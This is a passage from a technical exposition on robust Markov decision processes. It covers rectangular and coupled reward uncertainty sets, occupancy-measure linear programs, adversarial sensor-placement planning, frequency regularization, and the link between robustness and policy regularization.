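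$$\|Tv-Tw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute difference at any state. An operator with this property is called a contraction with factor $\gamma$.

The equation $v=Tv$ has at most one solution, because two solutions at distance $\delta$ would have to satisfy $\delta\le\gamma\delta$, which is possible only if $\delta=0$. A solution $v^*$ exists because each step of value iteration changes the values by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step, so the values converge. After $k$ steps, the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error.

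The contraction proof does not use rectangularity. Gadot and colleagues point out that the operator is a contraction for any set of rewards, but that for a coupled set its fixed point is the solution for a larger, rectangular set.

The defender does not know $v^*$ in advance but can still tell when to stop. If the next step would change no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, then all later steps together can change no value by more than $\varepsilon$. Grand-Clément gives the number of rounds that is always enough to reach this point:

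$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{\|v_1-v_0\|_\infty}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rfloor+1 .$$

In the interval example, starting from $v_0=0$, the first round gives 0.7. For an accuracy of 0.01, the formula gives 66 rounds, though 63 are enough. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same first-round result, the formula gives 886 rounds, because rewards far in the future matter more.

A policy computed from approximate values can lose more than the error in those values. If $v$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$ in every state, the policy that attains the maximum in $Tv$ guarantees a return within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible, from any starting state. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 0.18.

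An example with two states shows how the method accounts for future rewards. In state A, the agent can stay, with an observed reward of 1 that may be off by 0.5, or move to state B, with a reward known to be 0. In state B, it can only stay, with an observed reward of 0.8 that may be off by 0.1. When robust value iteration starts from zero, staying in A is better at first because its worst-case reward is 0.5, while moving earns 0. After four rounds, the values of A and B are about 1.72 and 2.41. In the fifth round, staying in A is worth $0.5+0.9\times1.72\approx2.05$ and moving is worth $0.9\times2.41\approx2.17$, so moving becomes the better action. The values converge to 6.3 for A and 7 for B. A naive agent would stay in A, where its worst-case return is 5.

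Policy iteration instead alternates between computing the worst-case values of the current policy and improving the policy at each state. Grand-Clément shows that its error also shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round, but warns that each round takes much more computation when transitions are uncertain, because evaluating a policy means solving the adversary's MDP. Evaluation is easier with uncertain rewards, because the action probabilities at each state determine the worst rewards there, and the values then follow from one system of linear equations.

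One can also find $v^*$ by minimizing the sum of the state values subject to $v(s)\ge Tv(s)$ at every state. This optimization problem is convex when only the rewards are uncertain, because the adversary's minimization does not involve $v$ and each $Tv(s)$ is therefore a maximum of linear functions of $v$ plus constants. Grand-Clément notes that the problem need not be convex when the transitions are uncertain, because $T$ then combines a maximum and a minimum that both involve $v$.

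### Why the fixed point is the maximin value

We show that $v^*$ is the maximin value by proving that some policy guarantees $v^*$ and that no policy guarantees more. Convergence alone does not establish this.

For the first part, let $\pi^*$ be a policy whose action probabilities attain the maximum in $Tv^*(s)$ at every state. Then $v^*$ satisfies the recursion for the worst-case values of $\pi^*$. That recursion is also a contraction, so $v^*$ is its only solution, and $v^*(s)$ is exactly the return that $\pi^*$ guarantees from $s$.

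To compare $\pi^*$ with another stationary policy $\pi$, let $v_\pi$ now denote the worst-case values of $\pi$. Applying $T$ never lowers these values, because $T$ lets the agent choose the best action probabilities for the next step instead of those of $\pi$. Higher inputs to $T$ never give lower outputs, so further applications never lower the values either. The sequence converges to $v^*$, so $v_\pi(s)\le v^*(s)$ at every state.

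This inequality holds at every state, so the same policy is best from every starting state and for every distribution over starting states. A coupled set does not guarantee this, because the adversary's best way to divide its budget can depend on where the agent starts.

The comparison so far covers only stationary policies. Ruling out an advantage for policies with memory, including those that track the rewards they receive, takes the minimax theorem. If two players each choose from a closed, bounded, convex set, and the payoff is linear in each player's choice when the other's is held fixed, the theorem states that it does not matter who commits first:

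$$\max_{\pi_s}\min_{r_s}\ \text{payoff}=\min_{r_s}\max_{\pi_s}\ \text{payoff}.$$

With $v^*$ held fixed, the expression inside the robust Bellman operator meets these conditions at each state if $\mathcal{R}_s$ is closed, bounded and convex. The adversary can therefore choose rewards at each state that limit the agent to $v^*(s)$, even if the agent chooses second. State-rectangularity allows the adversary to combine these choices into one admissible reward function $r^*$. Then $v^*$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for $r^*$, so no policy of any kind can earn more than $v^*(s)$ from $s$ under $r^*$. Because $r^*$ is admissible, no policy can guarantee more than $v^*(s)$ over the whole set.

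In the Euclidean example, $r^*$ assigns both actions a reward of about 0.561. Every policy earns about 5.61 against these rewards, including the one that always takes action 1. But the adversary can reduce that policy's return to 5.0 by switching to rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. Only the mixture with probability 0.65 leaves the adversary nothing to gain by switching. An agent that computes $r^*$ and then runs a standard solver on it could therefore get a policy that lacks the worst-case guarantee.

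If the set at a state is not convex, adding all mixtures of its members leaves $T$ unchanged, because a linear function reaches its minimum over the mixtures at one of the original members. Solving the equation still gives the best policy among those that do not depend on the rewards received. An agent that uses its past rewards to choose actions may do better, as in the earlier example where the agent learned after one step which of two reward functions held.

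### When the agent should randomize

With a state-action-rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomize. The worst reward for each action does not depend on the other actions' probabilities, so the agent's worst-case payoff is an average of fixed numbers, and no average exceeds its largest term. Grand-Clément adds that the adversary's set does not have to be convex in this case.

With a state-rectangular set, the worst reward for one action can depend on how often the agent takes the others. The worst-case payoff is then a concave function of the action probabilities, and a mixture of actions can maximize it, as it did for the Euclidean ball.

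The difference can also be described by what the adversary knows when it acts. An adversary that can set each action's reward separately does as much damage as one that sees the agent's action first, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. An adversary that must set the rewards for all the actions at a state together, knowing only the probability of each action, may use part of its budget on an action the agent does not take. Grand-Clément makes the same comparison with stochastic games, in which two players jointly control a changing state. State-action-rectangular problems resemble games where the players take turns, and state-rectangular ones resemble games where they move simultaneously.

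The agent may need to mix only a few actions. For uncertain transitions, Grand-Clément proves that some optimal policy uses at most d + 1 actions at each state, where d is the dimension of that state's admissible set. The proof also works for rewards. If a page lists ten products and one unknown number determines the bias in all ten scores, the set has dimension 1, so the agent never needs to mix more than two products.

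Randomization can be unwelcome in practice. In medical treatment, for example, Grand-Clément says it would be hard to explain to practitioners that a random number generator made part of the decision. However, restricting the agent to a single fixed action in the Euclidean example lowers its guarantee from 5.61 to 5.0.

A deterministic plan that changes over time can sometimes avoid this loss. If the agent takes action 1 for the first ten steps and action 2 after that, action 1 receives a discounted share of $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$, the same as under the best mixture. If the true rewards stay the same throughout, this plan also guarantees 5.61. But an adversary who can choose new rewards from the set at every step would lower the reward for whichever action it knows is next. The plan's guarantee would then fall to about 4.3, while the randomized policy would still guarantee 5.61.

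### Without discounting

The convergence proof requires $\gamma < 1$. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward per step has no discount factor, and the corresponding equation may have no solution.

Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study this problem for state-rectangular uncertainty in the transitions. Their equation looks for one number $g$, the average reward per step, and a number $u(s)$ for each state that measures how favorable it is as a starting point:

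$$u(s)+g=\max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{p_s}\ \sum_a\pi_s(a)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_s(s'\mid a)\,u(s')\Bigr].$$

Here $p_s$ ranges over the admissible transition probabilities at $s$. If two parts of an environment are cut off from each other and have different average rewards, no single $g$ fits both.

An MDP is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, ignoring states that it eventually leaves for good under any policy. Wang and Si prove that the equation has a solution if every MDP in the admissible set is weakly communicating and both players' sets of choices are closed, bounded and convex. The equation also has a solution if the MDP faced by the adversary is weakly communicating for every stationary policy of the agent. In that case, the sets need not be convex.

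If the robust Bellman equation has a solution, $g$ is the best average reward the agent can guarantee against an adversary who can adapt to the history. A stationary policy achieves this guarantee. If the adversary must keep the same transition probabilities forever and the agent can learn from experience, the agent may be able to guarantee more than $g$.

### Where rectangularity came from

Robust MDPs began as a way to deal with uncertain transition probabilities. Grand-Clément dates them to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who used what is now called a state-action-rectangular set and noted the similarity to stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

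The modern version of that model comes from Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Both papers gave methods for computing the adversary's best reply for several kinds of sets, including norm balls around estimated probabilities. Le Tallec studied the sets used in the more general model in a 2007 thesis and called them "state-rectangular". Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) introduced the name "s-rectangular" for that model.

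Rewards received less attention than transitions. Gadot and colleagues suggest this is because transitions are harder to handle, since a small error at one state can have unpredictable effects at others. Most later work nevertheless used rectangular sets for rewards too. Gadot and colleagues object that the only reason to assume rectangularity is to make computation easier.

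## Can the problem be solved without rectangularity?

The problem can be solved without rectangularity as long as only the rewards are uncertain. A defender who knows the transition probabilities can find the maximin policy for a coupled set by optimizing over occupancy measures instead of working state by state. If the set is a list of candidate reward functions or a polytope, this takes a single linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

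### The program over occupancy measures

A table of numbers $d(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy exactly when no entry is negative and every state $s'$ satisfies

$$\sum_a d(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a),$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The left side is the share of time the agent spends in $s'$. The right side accounts for that time: the agent either started there or arrived from somewhere. The maximin problem becomes

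$$\max_{d}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \langle d,r\rangle$$

subject to these equations and $d\ge 0$. Dividing each $d(s,a)$ by the total for its state then gives the policy.

For a finite list of candidate reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the defender adds a variable $t$ for the guaranteed return per step and maximizes it subject to $t\le\langle d,r_k\rangle$ for every $k$. With 20 states, 4 actions and three candidates, this linear program has 81 variables, 20 equations and three inequalities besides $d\ge0$.

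A polytope $\{r: Ar\le b\}$ usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so the defender cannot write one inequality for each. Linear programming duality gets around this by replacing the adversary's minimization with a maximization that has the same value:

$$\min_{r:\,Ar\le b}\langle d,r\rangle=\max_{y\ge 0,\ A^{\top}y=-d}\ -\langle b,y\rangle .$$

The defender can now maximize over $d$ and $y$ together, which is again a linear program. Each entry of $y$ measures how fast the policy's worst case would fall if the defender loosened the corresponding inequality, so a large entry marks an assumption about the attacker that deserves checking.

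For a Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$, the inner minimum is $\langle d,\hat r\rangle-\alpha\|d\|_2$, which is concave in $d$, so maximizing it is a convex program. Grand-Clément describes the list and polytope cases and extends the approach to sets defined by finitely many convex inequalities, provided a similar duality holds. For other closed, bounded, convex sets, an algorithm can alternate between improving the occupancy measure and improving the reward function, if it can minimize a linear function over the set.

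### Why a stationary policy is enough

The program considers only stationary policies, but policies that also use past states and actions can't achieve a better worst case. The occupancy measure of any such policy satisfies the equations above, so some stationary policy has the same one. The two policies earn the same return under every reward function and therefore have the same worst case. Grand-Clément points out that this argument requires the set of rewards to be closed and bounded, but not convex or rectangular.

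Convexity matters for the order in which the two sides choose. The occupancy measures form a polytope, and $\langle d,r\rangle$ is linear in $d$ and in $r$. If $\mathcal{R}$ is closed, bounded and convex, the minimax theorem gives

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}J(\pi,r)=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\max_{\pi}J(\pi,r).$$

The set therefore contains a reward function $r^*$ under which no policy can earn more than the maximin value. The proof in the previous section needed rectangularity because the adversary had to build such an $r^*$ from separate choices at each state. Here the theorem applies to the whole reward table at once.

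### A robot hiding from cameras

The linear program for a finite list dates back to at least 2003, when McMahan, Gordon and Blum used it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* to plan a robot's route past sensors that an opponent had hidden in a building. The robot knows what a sensor could see from each position but not where the opponent has put the sensors. Each placement gives one table of costs, and the robot minimizes its expected cost under the worst placement. In their main example, the best plan chooses randomly among several routes to three goals, while the opponent randomizes mostly among four placements, with probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11.

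Solving the linear program directly was slow on the computers of the time, so they developed a method that uses fast route planners. It starts with a guess at the opponent's mixture of placements and uses an ordinary planner to find the best route for the average costs under that mixture. It then adds this route to a list, finds the opponent's best mixture against the listed routes, and repeats until the planner returns a route already on the list. A second version also builds up the list of placements gradually, which helps when there are too many to write down. Two sensors and 100 possible positions already give 4,950 placements.

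On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 328 placements, the second version took 8.4 seconds and the direct program took 104.2. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, the times were 18.3 and 8,713 seconds, although McMahan, Gordon and Blum attribute part of that gap to the direct solver running short of memory. The same method would suit a defender who has a fast solver for ordinary MDPs and a long list of suspected corruptions.

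They also apply the program to a welding robot that has to satisfy three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision. Any judge can eliminate it, so the robot should maximize its lowest score. This is mathematically the same as maximizing the worst case against an adversary, although no adversary is involved.

### What the Bellman equation gets wrong

Without rectangularity, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. Grand-Clément shows this with the earlier two-state example, in which one unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the rewards in both states. In state 1, one action earns $1-t$ and the other earns $-1$. In state 2, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns $2t-1$. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts.

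An agent that starts in state 2 should take the safe action, because the risky one earns $-1$ if $t=0$. Suppose instead that the agent starts in either state with probability one half. In state 1 it should always take the action that earns $1-t$. If it takes the safe action in state 2 with probability $y$, its worst-case expected reward is $\tfrac12\min(y,\,1-y)$, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at $y=1/2$. Always playing safe in state 2 would guarantee only 0. The risky action helps because the adversary has to choose one $t$ for both states, and a low $t$ that reduces the risky action's reward in state 2 increases the agent's reward in state 1.

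The agent has to commit to this plan. If it recomputes the worst case once it is in state 2, it will switch to the safe action. An agent that always recomputes has a guarantee of 0, not 1/4, before it knows its starting state. In an ordinary MDP, replanning never causes this problem.

The robust Bellman equation cannot represent such a trade-off between states. At each state, the operator uses only the rewards that are possible there, without accounting for how they depend on the rewards elsewhere. Gadot and colleagues prove that for a coupled set, the operator's fixed point is therefore the solution for the smallest state-rectangular set containing the coupled one, which we will call the rectangular enclosure. In the two-state example, value iteration gives each state a value of 0, so the computed average is 0, while the true maximin value is 1/4. The computed value is still a valid guarantee,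 because the enclosure contains every reward function in the original set, but it can be far too low.

A larger example shows how far. An agent walks around a cycle of 100 states, starting at a random one, so it spends 1/100 of its time in each. The attacker has a shared Euclidean budget of $\alpha$ for changing the reward table. The agent's average loss per step is

$$\alpha\|d\|_2=\alpha\sqrt{100\times\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^2}=\frac{\alpha}{10}.$$

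The rectangular enclosure lets the attacker lower the reward in every state by $\alpha$, so the agent's loss per step is $\alpha$, ten times as large. On a cycle of $n$ states, the loss is $\sqrt n$ times as large, or $n$ times if the budget limits the total change instead of its Euclidean size.

An error of this size can change the decision. Suppose every state on the cycle has an observed reward of 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the agent could instead choose an option with a guaranteed reward of 0.8 per step. With the shared budget, the cycle guarantees 0.95 per step and is the better choice. Under the Bellman equation, the cycle's value is only 0.5 per step, so the agent chooses the other option and loses at least 0.15 per step.

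### When the attacker's budget renews

The larger loss is correct for a stronger attacker who sees the agent's current state and can use the full budget $\alpha$ again at every step. This attacker always puts all of $\alpha$ on the state the agent is in, so the agent loses $\alpha$ at every step, which matches the loss calculated from the enclosure.

The same reasoning works for any coupled set. Once the attacker knows the current state, only the rewards at that state matter for the current step. The attacker can pick whichever admissible reward function is worst there, and the limits linking rewards across states don't constrain this choice because the attacker chooses again at the next step. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for transition probabilities that change over time. An attacker that also sees the agent's action before choosing is equivalent to the smallest state-action-rectangular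 set. An attacker that must choose before seeing the state need not be equivalent to either enclosure.

For rewards, one can calculate how much an attacker gains from changing them over time without watching the agent. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, so that $d=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t p_t$. An attacker who makes one permanent change costs the agent $\alpha\|d\|_*$ per step, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. One who plans a separate change for every step costs it

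$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\alpha\,\|p_t\|_*\ \ge\ \alpha\,\|d\|_* .$$

The inequality holds because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. The two losses are equal if $p_t$ is the same at every step, as it is on the cycle with a random start. In that case, an attacker who cannot see the agent gains nothing from a renewed budget. If the agent's starting point is known, however, the attacker can choose in advance which state to target at each step.

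With $\gamma=0.99$, the cycle gives the following losses.

| What the attacker can do | Loss per step |
|---|---|
| Make one permanent change | $0.1\alpha$ |
| Make a new change each step, never learning where the agent is | $0.1\alpha$ |
| Make a new change each step, learning each state one step late | $0.991\alpha$ |
| Make a new change each step, seeing the current state | $\alpha$ |

Late information is almost as good as current information here, since the agent's next state on a cycle is predictable.

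These figures support the earlier objection to Gadot and colleagues' claim about rewards that vary over time. On the cycle, an attacker who follows the agent can keep every reward table inside the ball and still cause ten times the loss that their formula gives. Gadot and colleagues contrast their approach with work on stealthy attacks, in which a state-action pair has the same altered reward at every visit, but their guarantee for a coupled ball covers exactly these attacks. The guarantee also covers reward tables drawn independently at each step from one distribution, because the expected cost is the same as when one table is drawn at the start and kept, as McMahan, Gordon and Blum note.

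The defender's choice of uncertainty set should therefore depend on how the attacker changes the rewards. If the attacker edits a stored table once, before the agent plans, the defender should use the coupled set and solve the occupancy-measure program. If the attacker intercepts the reward signal while watching the agent, and the only limit is on each step's changes, the defender should use the rectangular enclosure, for which the Bellman equation gives the right answer.

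### If the agent can see its true rewards

So far, we have assumed that the agent learns nothing about the true rewards while acting. This always holds under false feedback, where the agent sees the same poisoned table however long it runs. It also holds for the robot in the building, which cannot detect the sensors. McMahan, Gordon and Blum add that the assumption is harmless if an observation comes too late to use, for instance if the robot has already lost by the time it notices a camera.

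If the robot could tell when a camera was watching it, it might first check whether a corridor was safe. The linear program cannot produce a policy that includes such a check. The problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to infer a hidden fact, here the opponent's choice, from what it sees. These problems are much harder to solve.

As explained earlier, observing the rewards cannot improve the guarantee if the set is closed, bounded and convex, but it can if the set is a list of candidates. In the example of three data suppliers, one of whom was bribed, a defender who later receives reliable outcomes could work out which supplier lied and plan accordingly. The program's policy would keep its guarantee, but a policy that learns could do better.

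The agent loses this advantage if the attacker can choose a new reward function from the list at every step, because the agent can no longer use what it learned about the last step to infer anything about the next one.

### A penalty for going to the same places

For norm balls, the worst reward function has a formula that suggests another way to solve the problem. Gadot and colleagues consider the $L_p$ norms, which include the total change ($p=1$), the Euclidean norm ($p=2$) and the largest single change ($p=\infty$). Let $q$ be the number that satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$, and rescale the policy's occupancy measure to $w=d_\pi/\|d_\pi\|_q$. In the worst case, the adversary lowers the reward of each state-action pair by

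$$\alpha\,w(s,a)^{q-1},$$

so the rewards fall most where the agent goes most often. Multiplying each reduction by $d_\pi(s,a)$ and adding them up gives a loss of $\alpha\|d_\pi\|_q$, so the worst-case return is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl[\langle d_\pi,\hat r\rangle-\alpha\|d_\pi\|_q\Bigr].$$

They call this frequency regularization. With the Euclidean norm and $n$ state-action pairs, the penalty is $\alpha$ if the agent stays with one pair forever and $\alpha/\sqrt n$ if it divides its time evenly among all of them. The agent therefore has a reason to spread its time across the whole environment, whereas the penalties from state-rectangular sets encourage it only to vary its actions within each state.

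For example, suppose an agent has to choose once between two places and then stay there. Place A has an observed reward of 1 per step and place B has one of 0.9. Each place has only one action, and the attacker has a shared Euclidean budget of 0.5. Choosing A guarantees 0.5 per step. If the agent chooses A with probability $4/7$ and B otherwise, the guarantee rises to

$$0.9+0.1\times\tfrac47-0.5\sqrt{\left(\tfrac47\right)^2+\left(\tfrac37\right)^2}=0.6 .$$

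If the attacker instead had a separate budget of 0.5 for each place, the agent would gain nothing by randomizing and should always choose A.

With the weighted norms mentioned earlier, the penalty counts visits more heavily where the rewards are easier to alter. Gadot and colleagues warn that every weight must be positive. If a reward has zero weight, changes to it don't count toward the attacker's limit, so the attacker can lower it without bound, and any policy that ever collects that reward has a worst-case return of minus infinity.

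### Following the gradient

Evaluating a given policy against a norm ball takes little more work than in an ordinary MDP. The defender computes the policy's occupancy measure, uses the formula to find the worst rewards, and evaluates the policy on them. Improving the policy is harder because a new action at one state changes how often the agent visits the others, which changes the penalty everywhere. The defender therefore can't switch to a better action at each state separately, as in an ordinary MDP.

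Gadot and colleagues instead adjust all the action probabilities a little at a time, in the direction that raises the worst-case return fastest. This direction, the gradient, is easy to compute because it is the ordinary policy gradient for the worst-case rewards under the current policy. Those rewards also shift as the policy changes, but the shift has no first-order effect on the return because the adversary has already minimized over the rewards.

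After $k$ steps of suitable size, the policy's worst-case return falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\frac{c\,|S|\,\beta}{k}\times(\text{initial shortfall}),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $c$ depends on the discount factor and on how differently policies distribute their visits, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradient can change. Halving this bound takes twice as many steps. A comparable bound that they cite for uncertain transitions grows with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the error there would take sixteen times as many. Both constants can be large, so the rate says more about how the method scales than about how long it takes on a particular problem.

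The proof covers every $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. If the limit is on the largest single change ($p = \infty$), the penalty is the same for every policy, so an ordinary solver is enough. If the limit is on the total change ($p = 1$), the penalty is $\alpha$ times the largest entry of $d_\pi$. This penalty has kinks where two entries tie for the largest, so the convergence proof does not apply. The linear program can still solve a small MDP exactly in this case, because the ball is a polytope.

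The gradient method is more useful when there are too many states for a table. For such problems, Gadot and colleagues train three functions together: the policy, an estimate of its worst-case value, and an estimate of how often it visits each state. The visits to a state depend on the visits to the states that lead into it, as in the equations at the start of this section, but their published update rule for visit frequencies uses the estimate for the state that comes next. In general, that rule does not converge to the correct frequencies, so it is unclear how closely the large-scale version applies the theory's penalty.

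### Two sets of experiments

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Gadot and colleagues compared one Euclidean ball over the whole reward table with a separate ball at each state, using small random MDPs with 5, 10 or 15 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. They trained a policy for each set at a range of radii and scored each policy by its average return in the worst 5% of 1,000 random reward tables.

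The shared ball did better and was less sensitive to the radius, but some of that stability comes from how the radius is measured. With 15 states, giving each state a radius of $\alpha$ allows a total change of Euclidean size $\sqrt{15}\,\alpha\approx3.9\alpha$, so the same increase in $\alpha$ makes the per-state agent more cautious by a much larger amount than the shared-ball agent. The difference in the best scores is stronger evidence for the shared ball, but the settings list only one random seed, and these MDPs are tiny.

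The other experiments used two simulated control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up enough momentum to get out of a valley. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk forward. Gadot and colleagues added a penalty to each reward function. The penalty applied only within a certain range, which covered weak accelerations in Mountain Car and positions near the center line in Ant. They trained with a range of 1 and tested with ranges from 0 to 2 in Mountain Car and from 0 to 4 in Ant.

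They compared their method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and with domain randomization, which varies the reward function during training. Domain randomization had an advantage because it trained on samples of the altered rewards, while the other two methods trained only on the original ones. Each result is an average over 10 runs. When the range was far from its training value, the frequency-regularized agent did better than both alternatives in both tasks.

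It also did better than PPO on the original reward, so PPO had not found the optimal policy for that reward. Gadot and colleagues point to earlier findings that regularization can improve average performance. Part of the advantage on the altered rewards may therefore come from better training in general rather than from protection against bad rewards. The alterations also changed only one number at a time and were not chosen to hurt the policy being tested, so an attack designed against the trained agent would be a harder test.

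### Why uncertain transitions are harder

The same solution does not work for coupled sets of transition probabilities. The program over occupancy measures works because fixed transitions determine the set of possible occupancy measures $d$, and the return is then linear in the rewards. If the adversary can change the transitions, it can change this set.

For a general coupled set of transitions, even finding the worst case of one given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Grand-Clément gives a proof based on the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The agent has only one action and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. The adversary controls how the agent moves along the links of the network, but the probabilities of moving to each point from all the points must sum to 1, which couples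 the states. To minimize the return, the adversary tries to keep the agent away from its starting point for as long as possible. In a network of $n$ points, it can push the return down to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when a complete round trip exists, so computing the worst case would also determine whether there is one.

The problem can still be solved for some coupled sets of transitions. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study a model in which all the transition probabilities are known mixtures of a few unknown distributions, called factors. In their simplest example, two states share a single unknown distribution over the next state. The rectangular enclosure would let the adversary choose a different distribution for each state. The paper shows that if the adversary can choose each factor independently, a form of robust value iteration finds the best policy,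 and that this policy does not need to randomize. The independence is essential because any set of transitions can be written as a mixture of enough factors.

A defender may distrust both the rewards and the transitions, for example if both come from the same tampered data. If each reward depends only on the current state and action, and the joint set of possible rewards and transitions is closed, bounded, convex and state-rectangular, the robust Bellman equation still solves the problem. In this combined setting, Grand-Clément's solution does require rectangularity for the rewards, because it uses state values instead of occupancy measures.

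If the reward also depends on the next state, even a convex, state-rectangular set is not enough. The expected reward then involves the product of two uncertain quantities, the probability of reaching a state and the reward for getting there. If both equal an unknown $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the expected reward is $\lambda^2$, and the possible pairs of expected reward and probability lie on a curve. A mixture of two points on this curve is generally not on it, so the set of pairs that determines the return is not convex, and the minimax theorem no longer applies.

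Grand-Clément, who used ChatGPT to find the proof, shows that evaluating a fixed policy in this setting is NP-hard even if only one state has any uncertainty. The proof encodes the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. The adversary picks a probability for each person, and the rewards depend on those probabilities so that the worst expected reward is $-1+1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of that group. For example, a worst case of $-0.75$ means that the largest group has four members. Most papers on joint uncertainty avoid this difficulty by assuming that rewards do not depend on the next state.

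## Why is robustness to corrupted rewards equivalent to regularization?

Regularization means adding a penalty to an objective to keep its solution from becoming too extreme. In reinforcement learning, designers often penalize policies that concentrate on a few actions, usually to make the agent explore or to stabilize training. When the possible rewards at each state form a norm ball, the robust Bellman equation contains a penalty of this kind. Every other state-rectangular set of rewards also produces a penalty. Conversely, the common penalties correspond to sets of possible rewards, though often not sets a defender would have chosen.

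### From a set of rewards to a penalty

The support function of a set $C$ of vectors measures how far the set extends in a direction $y$:

$$\sigma_C(y)=\max_{x\in C}\langle x,y\rangle .$$

For a ball of radius $\alpha$ around zero, this is $\alpha\|y\|_*$, the radius times the dual norm.

Let $\mathcal{U}_s$ contain the possible differences $u$ between the true and observed rewards at state $s$, so that $r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+u(a)$. In the recursion for a policy's worst-case value, only $u$ is up to the adversary, so everything else can move outside the minimum:

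$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr]+\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,u(a).$$

The lowest inner product with $\pi_s$ is minus the highest inner product with $-\pi_s$, so the last term equals $-\sigma_{\mathcal{U}_s}(-\pi_s)$. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved this result. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the worst-case return

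$$J(\pi,\hat r)-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\sigma_{\mathcal{U}_s}(-\pi_s),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$. The agent earns its ordinary return on the observed rewards and pays a penalty at every step.

If $\mathcal{U}_s$ is a ball, this is the penalty from the earlier worked example. If it is a list of candidates $u_1,\dots,u_K$, the penalty is the largest of the losses $-\langle\pi_s,u_k\rangle$. If the states share a budget, the penalty is instead the one on visits from the previous section, which does not split into one term per state.

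The computation no longer involves an adversary, so an agent can learn from ordinary experience without simulating bad rewards. With a Euclidean ball, for example, a policy-gradient agent only has to subtract $\alpha_s\,\pi(a\mid s)/\|\pi_s\|_2$ from its estimate of each action's worst-case value.

### The sets behind three standard penalties

We can also apply the same argument in reverse, starting from a penalty and looking for a set of possible true rewards that produces it. The Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, is 0 for a deterministic choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds this entropy to the reward, which is equivalent to penalizing its negative. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalizes departures from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Tsallis entropy also favors randomizing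 over actions, but unlike Shannon entropy, it lets the best policy give poor actions zero probability.

For each of these penalties, Derman and colleagues find an interval of possible differences for every state-action pair. The intervals have no upper bound, but this doesn't affect the worst case.

| Regularizer | Penalty at a state | Lower end of the interval for action $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | $\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$ | $\ln\bigl(1/\pi(a)\bigr)$ |
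| KL divergence | $\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\bigl(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)\bigr)$ | $\ln\bigl(\pi_0(a)/\pi(a)\bigr)$ |
| Tsallis entropy | $\tfrac12\bigl(\sum_a\pi(a)^2-1\bigr)$ | $\bigl(1-\pi(a)\bigr)/2$ |

Multiplying each lower end by the probability of its action and adding up gives minus the penalty, as the theorem requires.

The lower ends of all three intervals depend on the agent's own policy. Under Shannon entropy, the adversary has to raise an action's reward by at least 0.69 if the agent takes that action half the time, and by at least 4.6 if the agent takes it 1% of the time. A real attacker who altered a reward table before the agent started planning wouldn't have to meet these minimums, so the intervals don't show that an entropy-regularized agent resists a fixed attacker.

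An agent facing a fixed state-action-rectangular set never needs to randomize, yet entropy-regularized agents always do. Derman and colleagues point out that these facts are consistent, because their intervals depend on the policy and so the set is not fixed.

### A set that does not move

The claim about fixed attackers can be rescued with a different set. For a continuous convex penalty $\Omega$ on the action probabilities, take every difference $u$ that costs no action distribution $p$ more than its own penalty:

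$$\mathcal{U}=\Bigl\{u:\ -\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)\le\Omega(p)\ \text{ for every } p\Bigr\}.$$

No policy can lose more than its penalty over this set, and convexity ensures that the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily close to that penalty. The set does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the regularized return is an ordinary maximin problem.

For a KL penalty multiplied by a strength $\tau$, the condition simplifies to

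$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{-u(a)/\tau}\le 1 ,$$

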